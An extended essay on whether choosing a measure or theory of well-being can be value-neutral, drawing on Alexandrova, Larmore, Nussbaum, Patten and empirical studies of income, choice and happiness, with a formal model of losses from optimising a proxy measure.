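Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, explains why data alone are unlikely to settle which measure of well-being is right, although some economists and psychologists hope they eventually will. Researchers check a questionnaire by seeing whether its scores correlate with the things they should, and what those things are depends partly on what well-being is. His example is the U-index, the proportion of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. Researchers need a view about the good life to say that a country with a lower U-index is doing better, though not to calculate the index. Very few people think of their own well-being in terms of this proportion.

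Alexandrova has more faith in these checks, provided philosophers and scientists revise theories and measures together. Fumagalli objects that many combinations of theory and evidence fit together equally well, and that her approach doesn't say how to choose between them. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) adds that her argument assumes empirical findings can give us reason to revise a theory of well-being. Many moral philosophers deny this. A committed hedonist, for instance, won't give up hedonism just because scores on two questionnaires fail to correlate.

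Peters therefore has the stronger argument about research itself. A scientist can assert a carefully stated conditional without accepting its "if" clause, and the conditional still provides most of what a scientist needs. Peters also argues that defining well-being may come before science rather than being part of it, which would keep the science itself value-free. This matters little here, because somebody makes the value judgement either way. Alexandrova is right that choosing which conditionals to test is not neutral, and Peters agrees with her that scientists often leave out the "if".

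### Acting on a conditional

Suppose the adviser receives two well-supported findings: people like Maya do better to keep writing if well-being is life satisfaction, and better to work in an office if it is pleasure. Both can be true, but the adviser must choose between the theories to make a recommendation. The researchers have stayed neutral by leaving that value judgement to the adviser.

This is still useful, because the adviser now knows which judgement the decision depends on. If the two findings agreed, the adviser would not have to choose between the theories, as with Maya's choices and her diary. But that works only if one of the tested theories is true, and someone decided which theories to test. If every large survey measures life satisfaction and hardly any measure daily feelings like Maya's, the adviser will have figures for only one theory and may use it for that reason alone.

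Researchers also have some responsibility for what other people do with their results. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova imagines a scientist who announces that happy workers are more productive. Employers could use this finding to identify and fire miserable people. The scientist may only have been curious about a correlation, but Alexandrova thinks the public authority of science obliges the scientist to consider such uses. One reader replied that the investigation itself can be value-free, provided that researchers who claim to study human well-being measure something people value. Alexandrova answered that people define well-being in different ways, and that someone has to judge which definitions to prioritise.

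### Two dangers and three rules

Alexandrova names two dangers of mixed claims. *Imposition* occurs when researchers build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, Kahneman and colleagues proposed measuring national well-being by the average balance of positive and negative emotions, and citizens who also care about kindness, trust or justice could fairly object. *Inattention* occurs when researchers don't notice they are making a value judgement. For example, a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant whom Alexandrova had spoken to, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

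Peters thinks the conditional form already deals with both inattention and imposition. Researchers who state their definition are not inattentive, and if they may never call one definition the best, they can't impose it. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because a ministry can adopt the only measure with good data even if no scientist has recommended it. Peters would call that a moral failing rather than a lack of objectivity, since a small elite could produce objective findings about a definition that nobody else cares about. That seems right, but citizens would still have reason to object if their government used those findings.

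Alexandrova proposes three rules to guard against these dangers.

One proposal is for researchers to state their value assumptions, which often takes one sentence in a paper's methods section. This is harder when they have no theory of well-being to state. Some researchers, for example, measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and similar statistics, but usually don't say what child well-being is. Alexandrova thinks they should be able to say what it is, at least in outline.

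Researchers can check whether a result holds on every major theory of well-being. If it does, they don't need to choose between the theories. A good measure of child well-being, for example, picks out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, so it will be acceptable on most theories. But some results depend on the theory. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that high income improves people's evaluations of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

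If a result depends on which definition of well-being is used, Alexandrova suggests bringing together scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a representative sample of the people it will affect. They would hear the case for each definition and try to agree on one. She offers the UK statistical office's public consultation of 2010 to 2012 as a rough precedent. The office asked people whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture and struck the right balance between objective and subjective, and it ended up including almost everything it practically could.

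Alexandrova and Fabian later tried a more intensive version with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to work out what "thriving" means for the people it helps. According to *The Value of Researcher Reflexivity in the Coproduction of Public Policy*, the team began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which reaches 5,000 people, and received 1,500 responses. A working group of three academics, five of the charity's staff and four people with lived experience then interviewed one another over several months.

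Besser, reviewing Alexandrova's *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, worries that the last rule may hand disputes to politics too quickly. If hedonism is true, a vote against it doesn't make it false. Alexandrova can accept this, because she wants consultation to make a measure trustworthy and doesn't claim it makes the measure correct. But the rule can't make a measure neutral either. Someone has to decide who counts as a relevant party, and in the Turn2us group the people with lived experience were outnumbered two to one. Alexandrova also expects trust only from people who have had a hearing and whose views are "admissible in a democracy". The elders who claim authority over what is good for their community might not qualify. Even a measure that includes as much as possible, like the statistical office's, needs weights, as Taylor's markers did.

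### One measure or many

Consultation takes time and money, and a single survey question is cheap. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, argue that this is pushing the science of well-being towards one measure. Economists who study happiness typically estimate an equation of this form:

Wᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Wᵢₜ is the well-being that person *i* reports at time *t*, and xᵢₜ lists circumstances such as income and employment. β is the change in W associated with each circumstance, α is a constant, and εᵢₜ covers measurement error and factors the survey missed. The equation allows any measure of well-being for W, as long as it is a single number. Life satisfaction meets that requirement, and most of the big surveys already measure it. Economists have used this framework to weigh the costs and benefits of ending the UK's Covid lockdown.

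A researcher who chooses life satisfaction because the data are available has a neutral justification in Patten's sense, since convenience is not a reason to favour any conception of the good. Defenders who call the measure democratic add that researchers who use it don't have to decide how to weight several indicators. Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that it is democratic only in a very limited sense. Respondents do not get to discuss what well-being means to them, and they have no way to reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied with, like a product. Researchers avoid choosing weights only because they have already decided that each person's own verdict is what they should record.

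Mitchell and Alexandrova want researchers to keep using several definitions, measures and methods, including long interviews in which people explain in their own terms what a good life is. This would help the adviser find evidence for advice that depends on different definitions of well-being, but it would also make results harder to compare across studies.

They also defend a more controversial pluralism, on which "well-being" properly means different things in different settings. A nurse caring for a dying patient and a planner designing a suburb may need definitions that hardly overlap, and on this view neither is part of a more complete definition. Hedonists will disagree, so this view also takes a side. Alexandrova similarly rules out hedonism and desire theories as accounts of *child* well-being but claims not to criticise them in general. Besser asks whether failing as an account of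 child well-being is a problem for hedonism. It surely is if hedonism is a theory of what is good for anyone, as most of its supporters intend.

### Conceptions that the usual measures miss

Even a wide choice of measures may come from a narrow range of traditions. *Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Theories of Wellbeing and Their Suitability for Wellbeing Policy* (Mackean, Shakespeare and Fisher, 2022) reviewed 333 works, 205 of them about Indigenous peoples in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and sorted their theories into twelve types. Five types treat well-being as a property of individuals, such as their health, behaviour, feelings, abilities or satisfied preferences. Every theory that closely fitted one of these five was non-Indigenous in origin, and researchers commonly use such theories to design measures. Indigenous theories tended to describe well-being in terms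 of relationships with family, culture and the natural world. The review selected works to illustrate types of theory, not to survey the whole literature, so its counts don't show how common each view is. Its findings do suggest that the standard measures grew out of theories that focus on individuals.

Osei-Tutu, Dzokoto and colleagues (2020) argue in *Cultural Models of Well-Being Implicit in Four Ghanaian Languages* that researchers in Africa typically impose Western conceptions and measures. An earlier study in Ghana had asked people about "well-being" in English, which may have steered their answers. This team instead interviewed 34 religious custodians, including Muslims, Christians and followers of African Traditional Religion, about related words in Akan, Dagbani, Ewe and Ga. Happiness or joy came up in all four languages, as did a broader idea of good living that included moral conduct,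 material success and proper relations with other people. Speakers of three of the languages also mentioned peace of mind. One Ewe speaker described a person who is well as someone who lacks nothing, obeys the laws and helps others out of trouble.

Religious leaders may stress morality more than their neighbours do, and some of the interviewers' prompts already meant "good living". The study also does not refute hedonism, because a hedonist can say that good conduct benefits people only by making them happier. But a survey of moods would miss much of what these speakers had in mind. A life-satisfaction question would do better, because respondents could judge their lives by how well they had met their obligations. Their own verdict would still be decisive, though, and someone can neglect his relatives and still be satisfied with his life.

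Relational theories raise a further problem for any programme that adds up individual scores. If part of a community's well-being lies in its connection to its land, no individual's questionnaire score includes that part, so the total omits it even if the questions are carefully chosen.

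## The view that the best theory should be chosen, neutral or not

On this view, the adviser should find out which theory of well-being is true, or has the best arguments behind it, and help Maya accordingly. The choice is value-laden, but that is no objection to it. If somebody has to make the value judgement that researchers leave to the adviser, the adviser could try to make it correctly. A judge who has to decide whether a punishment is cruel also makes a value judgement, and we expect the judge to have good reasons, not to be neutral about cruelty.

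On this view, there is a best theory to find, and the adviser may act on it even if Maya rejects it. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

### Being right and being entitled to act

Moral realists think that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Neither position commits someone to a particular theory of well-being. A realist can be a preference theorist, for example, and think it is a fact that people benefit from getting what they want. Realists also don't have to favour promoting the true theory, and anti-realists don't have to favour leaving people alone, though these may seem the natural positions.

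The philosopher Charles Larmore is a realist about reasons. Richard Kraut's review of Larmore's *The Autonomy of Morality* describes a view on which reasons are as real as minds and matter. But in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) also argues that reasonable people naturally disagree about the good life, and that "the more we talk, the more we disagree". Since laws are coercive, he thinks they should rest on principles that people can share despite this disagreement, and an account of the good life could be true without meeting that condition.

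An anti-realist adviser thinks that "achievement makes a life go well" expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. She might still hold that attitude passionately and steer every client towards a demanding career. Her anti-realism gives her no reason to stop, because if no value judgement is objectively true, then "advisers should not impose their ideals" isn't objectively true either.

Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, tries to derive neutrality from scepticism without any moral premise. His sceptic asks for the reasons behind a moral claim, then for the reasons behind those, until the other person reaches an axiom and has no further reasons to give. When two people's axioms conflict, the sceptic sees no basis for choosing between them. Carroll then argues that, under certain minimal conditions, rational people bargaining over what the state may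 do would insist on neutrality. His argument relies mostly on this bargain, which produces neutrality of effect, not the neutrality of justification that liberals usually defend. Carroll also concedes that the bargaining might never end, because new coalitions could keep forming. And a group strong enough to enforce its own way of life might see little reason to bargain.

An adviser who has found the right theory still needs some authority to act on it. Liberalism Rekindled's *Power and Truth* contrasts two accounts of political authority. In the first, which it associates with the philosopher Joseph Raz, authorities earn their position by helping people act on reasons that already apply to them. In the second, authority depends on something less directly tied to the truth, such as whether reasonable people could accept it. An excellent record of judging careers would give an adviser some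 claim to be followed on the first account, but might count for little on the second.

### Ways of finding the best theory

Philosophers mostly test theories of well-being against intuitions about cases, such as an addict or a man who spends his life counting blades of grass. The intuition that the grass-counter wastes his life is a value judgement, and a tradition that prizes contemplation might not share it. The method is therefore not neutral, but its results can be corrected. For example, a hedonist can argue that status quo bias explains why people refuse the experience machine, and others can test that explanation.

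The adviser might worry that her intuitions are just a product of her upbringing. In *Respect for Persons*, Larmore (2005) argues that a belief's accidental history is no reason to hold it less firmly, because we should back away from a belief only when we have positive grounds for doubt. That seems right, but learning that equally thoughtful people react differently to the grass-counter could be such a ground. In *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, Edenberg (2025) advises political liberals to take no position on how such disagreement should affect people's beliefs. An adviser who wants to know which theory of well-being is true has to answer that question, even if a theory of legitimate government may be able to leave it open.

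A philosopher who gives explanatory simplicity a lot of weight will tend to favour theories with a single good, even though simplicity looks more neutral because it doesn't mention any way of life. Hedonism names one good and explains the value of everything else by its contribution to that good, while an objective list leaves open why these items are on it and not others. Some perfectionists answer by deriving the list from human nature, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts that any account of human nature both explains the list and gives plausible results. Nobody has shown that the human good is simple, and how much weight to give simplicity depends on how far one trusts the intuitions that a simple theory has to override.

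Studies of ordinary usage can establish what people mean by their words. The Ghanaian interviewees included moral conduct in good living, but a hedonist can reply that they were describing an admirable life as well as a beneficial one. Surveys of usage cannot show whether the hedonist is right.

Philosophers disagree about these methods. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 49.5% of respondents accepted intuition-based philosophy as one of the most useful or important methods and 29.0% rejected it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). In the same survey, 32.6% accepted experimental philosophy, which includes studies of what ordinary people say about cases, and 35.9% rejected it.

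The same survey asked about well-being. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer:

| View of well-being | All who accept or lean towards it | Those who chose only this view |
|---|---|---|
| Objective-list theory | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Other | 20.1% | not given |

Fewer than one in five of these philosophers favoured preference satisfaction, which makes it hard to treat that theory as the uncontroversial default. The figures are much weaker evidence that objective-list theory is true. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey. The question about well-being was compulsory for only a sixth of respondents, so most of the roughly 970 who answered it had volunteered for extra questions. About four-fifths of all respondents identified with the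 analytic tradition, and none of the survey's questions came from non-Western philosophy. Life-satisfaction theory was not among the options. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the answer options often left out possible views.

Even a perfect sample of philosophers would not make their opinions independent. Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach the same conclusion separately, but philosophers learn from the same examples. In the survey, 76.9% would refuse to enter the experience machine and 13.3% would enter. If most of them rejected hedonism because a teacher showed them Nozick's example, a thousand answers against it may provide little more evidence than the example does. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't claim their results are a guide to it.

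The philosophers in the majority, who ticked "objective list", could also have different lists, or the same list with different weights. An adviser who deferred to them would know that some things are good for Maya whether or not she wants them, but not whether achievement matters more than friendship.

### The perfectionist case

Suppose the adviser does settle on a list and weights. Political perfectionists think institutions may promote a good life on the ground that it is good. Tahzib (2019) separates this from the stronger claim that the state *must* do so. If some lives are better than others, that is a reason to favour policies that help people lead the better ones, unless the policies would fail or wrong somebody. According to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2022), perfectionists today generally don't want the state to pursue a religious doctrine. A typical proposal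 is a subsidy for the arts.

Raz thinks autonomy is part of a good life, but only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile. On his view, Maya loses nothing of value if the state closes a casino where she might have wasted her life. But she needs worthwhile options, and these can disappear without support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that strict neutrality could threaten "many cherished aspects of our culture". If nobody funds libraries or small publishers, for example, Maya may be free to write a novel but have no way to get it to readers.

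Other perfectionists concentrate on the arguments for neutrality. George Sher's *Beyond Neutrality* considers four of them before defending an objective account of the good. Two appeal to autonomy, one as something valuable and the other as something the state must respect. The third is that a state which takes sides is dangerous, and the fourth is that we should doubt claims about what is good. Steven Wall argues that neutralists overvalue agreement compared with other goods. Arneson's "autopsy" of neutrality, *Liberal neutrality on the good*, describes it as an attempt to extend religious tolerance to every controversy about how to live. The comparison seems strained when the state funds novelists, since a grant doesn't ask anyone to profess a faith.

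Perfectionists needn't think that one way of life is best for everybody. Friendship and understanding may both be good, with no fact about which is better. Wall therefore proposes a restricted neutrality, under which a state that promotes the good should support two ideals even-handedly when people in the society hold them and reason can't rank them. A programme that followed this rule might treat Maya's novel and the job alike but not pay a client to count grass. Somebody would have to decide which lives are good, and the programme would be neutral only among those.

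### Error, abuse and disrespect

One worry is that officials will misjudge what is good, or use it as an excuse to control people. Perfectionists accept this about particular governments and particular goods. For example, a state that tried to promote friendship directly might well do more harm than good. But they reject the conclusion that no state should ever promote the good, partly because a state too incompetent to do that may also be too incompetent to enforce justice. Sher argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent abuses of power, and that legal rights can provide protection.

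This answers the case for a complete ban, but it is less reassuring about an optimiser. A ministry that wrongly subsidises opera wastes some money, whereas a programme that ranks all its options by one mistaken theory repeats the mistake in every decision. The harder it optimises, the more it will sacrifice whatever the theory leaves out.

Another objection, about respect, applies even when the official is right. Larmore thinks that respecting people means engaging their capacity to respond to reasons, so political principles should be as justifiable to them as to us. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum adds that people's doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that when the government denigrates those doctrines, it suggests the people themselves are "less worthy than other citizens". Raz replies that people can change their views, and that a government that explains why it favours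 an ideal treats its citizens as capable of judging the explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for neutralists. If a view deserves respect only when its holder has weighed the evidence carefully, then many views don't qualify, and the state may disfavour them. If any sincere attempt to find meaning qualifies, then astrology does too, and it is hard to see how protecting it honours people's capacity to reason. The problem is serious for Larmore, but Nussbaum can avoid it by saying that the search for meaning itself deserves respect, however badly someone reasons.

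The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects even to gentler methods such as taxes and subsidies. He thinks they manipulate people by changing the payoffs and insult them by treating them as unable to decide on the merits. Sher replies that all governments shape people's preferences and incentives, so one that does it on purpose needn't reduce their autonomy any further. This reply addresses the effect on people but not the insult, which depends on the government's intention. If a landlord keeps you awake to drive you out, you lose no more sleep than you would from necessary repairs, but you have an extra complaint. Perfectionists answer that presuming people can be mistaken doesn't insult them. Governments presume it whenever they enforce a disputed view of justice, and nobody concludes that they deny the dissenters' equality.

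Will Kymlicka objects that promoting the good will fail, because nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses its value. This is plausible for prayer, but less clear for someone who has no opinion about art, visits a museum because of a tax break and ends up enjoying it. The perfectionist philosopher Thomas Hurka notes that the argument is also weaker against closing off bad options, since people can still choose among the rest according to their own values. Kymlicka's premise is itself a claim about well-being, which an objective-list theorist may deny.

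### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum tries to keep an objective list while showing people the respect that she thinks perfectionists don't. Her list has ten capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with other people; a relationship with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that the state should secure these opportunities and let people decide whether to use them, so that someone with enough to eat can still choose to fast.

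According to *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025), the list is meant to be the basis for an "overlapping consensus" about what a constitutional democracy owes its citizens. Rawls's term means that people with different world views accept the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Catholic might value practical reason as a gift from God, and an atheist might value it as a condition of living well. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, contrasts this with the economist Amartya Sen's view of capabilities as a revision of Rawls's primary goods. Capabilities have an advantage over income as a measure because they reflect the difference between Arneson's Smith, with his expensive crutches, and Jones.

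It is less clear whether the consensus justifies the list or Nussbaum has already justified it in some other way. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, identifies three methods in her work: interpreting how people understand themselves, looking for necessary features of human life, and seeking an overlapping consensus. He doubts that the first two can produce liberal principles. The third is awkward because the elders who claim authority over their community may object to practical reason, which includes planning one's own life. If their objection counts, the list loses an item that Nussbaum considers central, and if it doesn't, the consensus is only among people who already accept something like equal dignity.

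The list is also better suited to writing a constitution than to advising someone. Maya has the capability both to write and to take the job. Nussbaum's theory explains why the state should protect both capabilities, but it leaves the choice between them to Maya.

### Whether neutrality refutes itself

Most objections to perfectionism appeal to autonomy, respect or equality, which people also disagree about, so perfectionists can accuse neutralists of taking sides. The charge clearly applies to John Stuart Mill. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes Larmore's reading of Mill. On this reading, Mill's principles have "first-level" neutrality because they don't favour one way of life over another, but they lack "second-level" neutrality because he defends them by appealing to an ideal of individuality.

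Larmore doesn't want to found liberalism on individualism. Since the Romantic period, he argues, many reasonable people have come to think that belonging to a tradition can be worth more than standing back from it to choose, and such a liberalism would take sides against them. He therefore relies only on respect for persons, which he thinks individualists and traditionalists can share. For him, this respect is a moral commitment that comes before the search for agreement and explains why anyone should look for it. He doesn't claim that respect is neutral, or that people ought to respect each other only because they have agreed to.

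Whether the charge refutes neutrality depends on which version is defended. Patten distinguishes an "upstream" version, on which neutrality is a master principle that constrains every other justification, from a "downstream" version, on which neutrality follows from values that are not claimed to be neutral. The charge refutes only the upstream version, because neutrality can rest on such values, just as a referee can believe in fair play and still be impartial. Patten bases his own version on the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good.

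Defenders of the downstream version still have to argue for their values, and Carroll warns that such arguments can beg the question against people who reject the premise. Patten argues that such people contradict themselves if they demand neutral treatment for a way of life that denies others self-determination, because they claim an opportunity that they would refuse to others. But the elders needn't demand neutral treatment. They might ask the state to support them on the grounds that they are right, and then the only answer is to argue that they are wrong about what people owe one another.

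Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other considerations can defeat, because it rests on one value among several. He would let a government burden people's religious commitments only if it had a compelling purpose and no less burdensome way to achieve it, but he would require much less justification for slightly disadvantaging a hobby. He is closer to the perfectionists than the labels suggest, since he accepts that promoting something valuable can sometimes justify departing from neutrality. He also thinks that this reason doesn't apply to private individuals in the same way as to governments. A small charity that helps novelists finish their books may therefore be free to tell Maya that literature is worth the sacrifice, at least while she can easily get advice elsewhere.

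## How often the theories disagree about what to do

A small charity can tell Maya that literature is worth the sacrifice, but a hedonist would advise her differently. If the theories rarely disagree like this about what to do, it matters much less that choosing between them is not neutral. Many writers think such disagreements are rare. Plant quotes Haybron's remark that theories of well-being "tend to agree in broad terms about which lives are ...", and some utilitarians say that their practical conclusions are unlikely to depend on which theory is true.

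It is easy to find cases where the major theories agree. They overlap in content, since most objective lists include pleasure, most people want to be happy, and people usually enjoy getting what they want. Supporters of every major theory can also recommend a bed net for a child at risk of malaria, for the same reasons that put health on Taylor's list of markers. But malaria is bad in almost every way, so this example is a weak test of how often the theories agree. Decisions in which people must give up one thing they value for another are a better test.

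### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put 13 such decisions to 2,699 people in the United States: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a national telephone sample and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 and allows six. The researchers asked people which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

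How often people's choices matched their expected happiness varied widely between scenarios. In the national sample, 92% of people gave matching answers about the two jobs. Among students who expected either their passion or a more practical career to make them happier, only 62% would choose the happier option. Another 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the career, and 3% expected to be happier in the career but would follow their passion. More than half of the students who thought their passion would make them happier would have turned it down. Choice and expected happiness matched least often in this scenario and several others that the researchers had based on what students listed as their most important decisions.

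Careless answers can't easily explain the mismatches, because they would not consistently favour one side. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers failed to match, in no clear direction. But in all seven scenarios that involved more money, more people chose the money than predicted it would make them happier. The researchers also surveyed 230 students twice so that they could correct for unreliable answers. After this correction, a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped to explain choices, although expected happiness was by far the best single predictor. Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap between choices and predictions. When different people answered each question, the average difference between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it fell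 from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

Some mismatches have nothing to do with theories of well-being. A person who gives up a concert to do the right thing may be accepting less happiness for somebody else's sake. A preference theorist who counts only desires about one's own life needn't say that this person benefits. The figures may therefore overstate how often hedonists and preference theorists disagree about what is good for the chooser. They also don't cover objective-list theories, which could conflict with both.

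The choices in that study were hypothetical. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), Benjamin and the same co-authors surveyed 561 medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The students had thought about their rankings for months, and the national matching system gave them good reason to rank honestly. They rated their top four posts for prestige, social life and seven other features, and predicted how happy and how satisfied they would be in each. If two posts were otherwise alike but one was 20 points more prestigious on a 100-point scale, students had an estimated 62% chance of preferring the more prestigious post, but were no more likely to expect to be happier there than in the other.

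Despite such differences, the rankings often agreed. The researchers compared the posts two at a time and excluded ties. Students preferred the post where they expected to be happier in 71% of cases, and the one where they expected higher life satisfaction in 77%. The rate was 80% for the "ladder" question, which asks people to place their lives on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible. The true rates may be lower, because the students predicted their happiness after reporting their choices and may have adjusted their predictions to fit.

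The study's estimates for two features show how the rankings can agree so often when the weights differ so much. In the students' choices, prestige had a weight of 2.5 and social life 1.6. In their predictions of happiness, prestige had no weight and social life 3.3. If one post is 20 points ahead on both features, it wins on either set of weights. If it is 20 points ahead on prestige and 20 behind on social life, it wins on the weights for choice and loses on the weights for happiness. A post that is better on one feature tends to be better on others too, which may help explain the high rate of agreement. Many public decisions, however, involve trade-offs between features. A cigarette tax, for example, improves smokers' health but reduces their wealth.

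### Disagreements that better data can remove

When two measures favour different options, the theories behind them may disagree, or one of the measures may be faulty. Asking whether the conflict would remain with perfect measurement can help distinguish these cases. The long dispute about income and happiness shows how easily people can confuse faulty measurement with disagreement between theories.

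Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. People's ratings of their lives on the ladder rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. Their emotions on the previous day also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Raising a household's income from $100,000 to $200,000 therefore seemed to benefit it if well-being is life satisfaction, but not if well-being is pleasure.

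Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000*, found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income to well beyond $200,000, with no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. It kept rising for everyone else, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above that income than below it. The paper traced the earlier result largely to Gallup's yes-or-no questions. People with high incomes already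 averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive emotions, so the survey could record little further improvement. Much of the apparent conflict between pleasure and life satisfaction was therefore due to the questions. The paper also found that income had little to do with happiness at any level, since median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

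Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the joint study took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier paper instead of estimating it, and used a method that allowed happiness to jump at that point. But later work also casts doubt on a general plateau. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) reports that two samples of wealthy people were considerably happier than people with high incomes. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, links economic growth to both better emotions and higher life satisfaction, and suggests that crude measures of emotion may partly explain why earlier studies found only a weak link.

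Even if every measure improves with income, they can still support different priorities. Kahneman and Deaton compared several circumstances with a roughly fourfold difference in income, which they used as a unit:

| Circumstance | Association with sadness and worry | Association with ladder score |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly fourfold higher income | 1.00 better | 1.00 better |
| Diagnosed health condition, such as diabetes or cancer | 1.22 worse | 0.48 worse |
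| Spending the previous day alone | 2.10 worse | 0.75 worse |

An official who wanted to reduce sadness and worry would put illness and isolation ahead of income, while one who wanted to raise ladder scores would put income first. The ceiling on Gallup's questions is less of a problem here, because the joint study concluded that the questions work well as measures of unhappiness. However, these are associations, so they don't show how much a clinic or a cash grant would achieve. The figure for isolation may also be too high, because people reported their company and their feelings for the same day. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, a broader comparison using data on 1.2 million people in 162 countries, similarly found that a composite score for flourishing was correlated with the ladder but showed different patterns by region, age and year.

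Conversely, a disagreement between theories can look like faulty measurement. Hersch's example of the colonoscopy patients comes from a 1996 study by Redelmeier and Kahneman. A hedonist who counts pain as it occurs will treat a patient's memory as an unreliable record. Suppose a doctor added a few minutes of mild discomfort at the end of the procedure, and patients then remembered the whole thing as less unpleasant and said they preferred it that way. A perfect record of their pain would show that the longer procedure hurt more in total, but it wouldn't settle whether that procedure was worse for them, since some preference theorists would accept the patients' stated preference.

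### Choosing among many options

Studies like these mostly compare two or a few options. An optimiser may compare thousands, and the loss from using the wrong theory then increases even if the theories agree just as often.

Suppose that an adviser scores every option by preference satisfaction, X, and that a critic would have scored it by pleasure, Y. Put both scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the options. Assume that the options are independent of one another and that X and Y are jointly normally distributed with correlation ρ. Then

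Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable, independent of X, that stands for whatever affects pleasure without affecting preference satisfaction.

Let eₙ be the highest score one can expect among *n* options. If the adviser picks the option with the highest X, its expected X is eₙ. Its expected Z is 0, because the adviser paid no attention to Z, so its expected Y is ρeₙ. Had the adviser picked the option with the highest Y, its expected Y would have been eₙ. By the critic's standard, the adviser's choice therefore falls short by

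eₙ − ρeₙ = (1 − ρ)eₙ

| Number of options | eₙ | Shortfall if ρ = 0.9 | Shortfall if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.49 | 2.43 |

A correlation of 0.9 is quite a generous assumption in favour of the view that the theories converge. If scores are normally distributed, two measures with that correlation would rank a random pair of options the same way about 86% of the time, slightly more often than choice and expected happiness matched in the 13 scenarios.

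On these assumptions, the shortfall only roughly doubles as the number of options rises from 10 to 1,000, and it stays at 10% of what the critic could have gained. The best of 1,000 options by preference satisfaction has an expected pleasure score of 2.92, whereas the best of 10 by pleasure scores only 1.54. A hedonist would therefore do better with a preference theorist choosing from 1,000 options than with a fellow hedonist choosing from 10.

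The same formula applies if X is just a noisy measure of Y. Better data would then raise the correlation and reduce the loss, but pleasure and preference satisfaction are different things however good the data is.

One of the two most doubtful assumptions is that somebody knows the right correlation. It has to hold across the available options, but most surveys report correlations across people. Kahneman and Deaton found correlations below 0.31 between ladder scores and emotions, but an adviser can't infer from this how closely the two measures would agree about a list of policies.

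The other assumption is that the scores are jointly normal, which implies that the relation between them is the same at the extremes as in the middle. Suppose instead that one option in 10,000 scores higher than all ordinary options on preference satisfaction but very low on pleasure. An adviser who maximises preference satisfaction will choose such an option whenever one is available. The chance that at least one is available is about one in 1,000 if the adviser considers 10 options, about 10% with 1,000 options, and almost certain with 100,000. A study of a few hundred ordinary options would probably include none of these exceptions, so the correlation it reported would not reveal them.

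### Where the ideals separate

The best possible life according to one theory may be terrible according to another. Suppose the programme could implant a device that would keep Maya in intense pleasure for the rest of her life, while she wrote nothing and saw nobody. This life would be close to perfect according to hedonism. An objective-list theorist would say it contained a great deal of one good, pleasure, and almost none of the others. A preference theorist would have to decide whether to count Maya's present horror of the device or her later wish to keep it.

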